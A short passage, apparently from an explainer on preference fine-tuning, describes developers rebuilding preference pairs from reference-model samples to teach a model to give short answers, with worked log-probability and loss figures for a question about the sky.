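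More steps or a higher rank would not fix this, so the developers change the pairs. They replace each long answer with a long one sampled from the reference model, then train again from that model. For the sky question, the short answer's log-probability rises from −40 to −37 and the long one's falls from −95 to −122, which gives a loss of 0.049. This time 86% of the new answers are short, and the one about the sky is "Air molecules scatter blue light the most."
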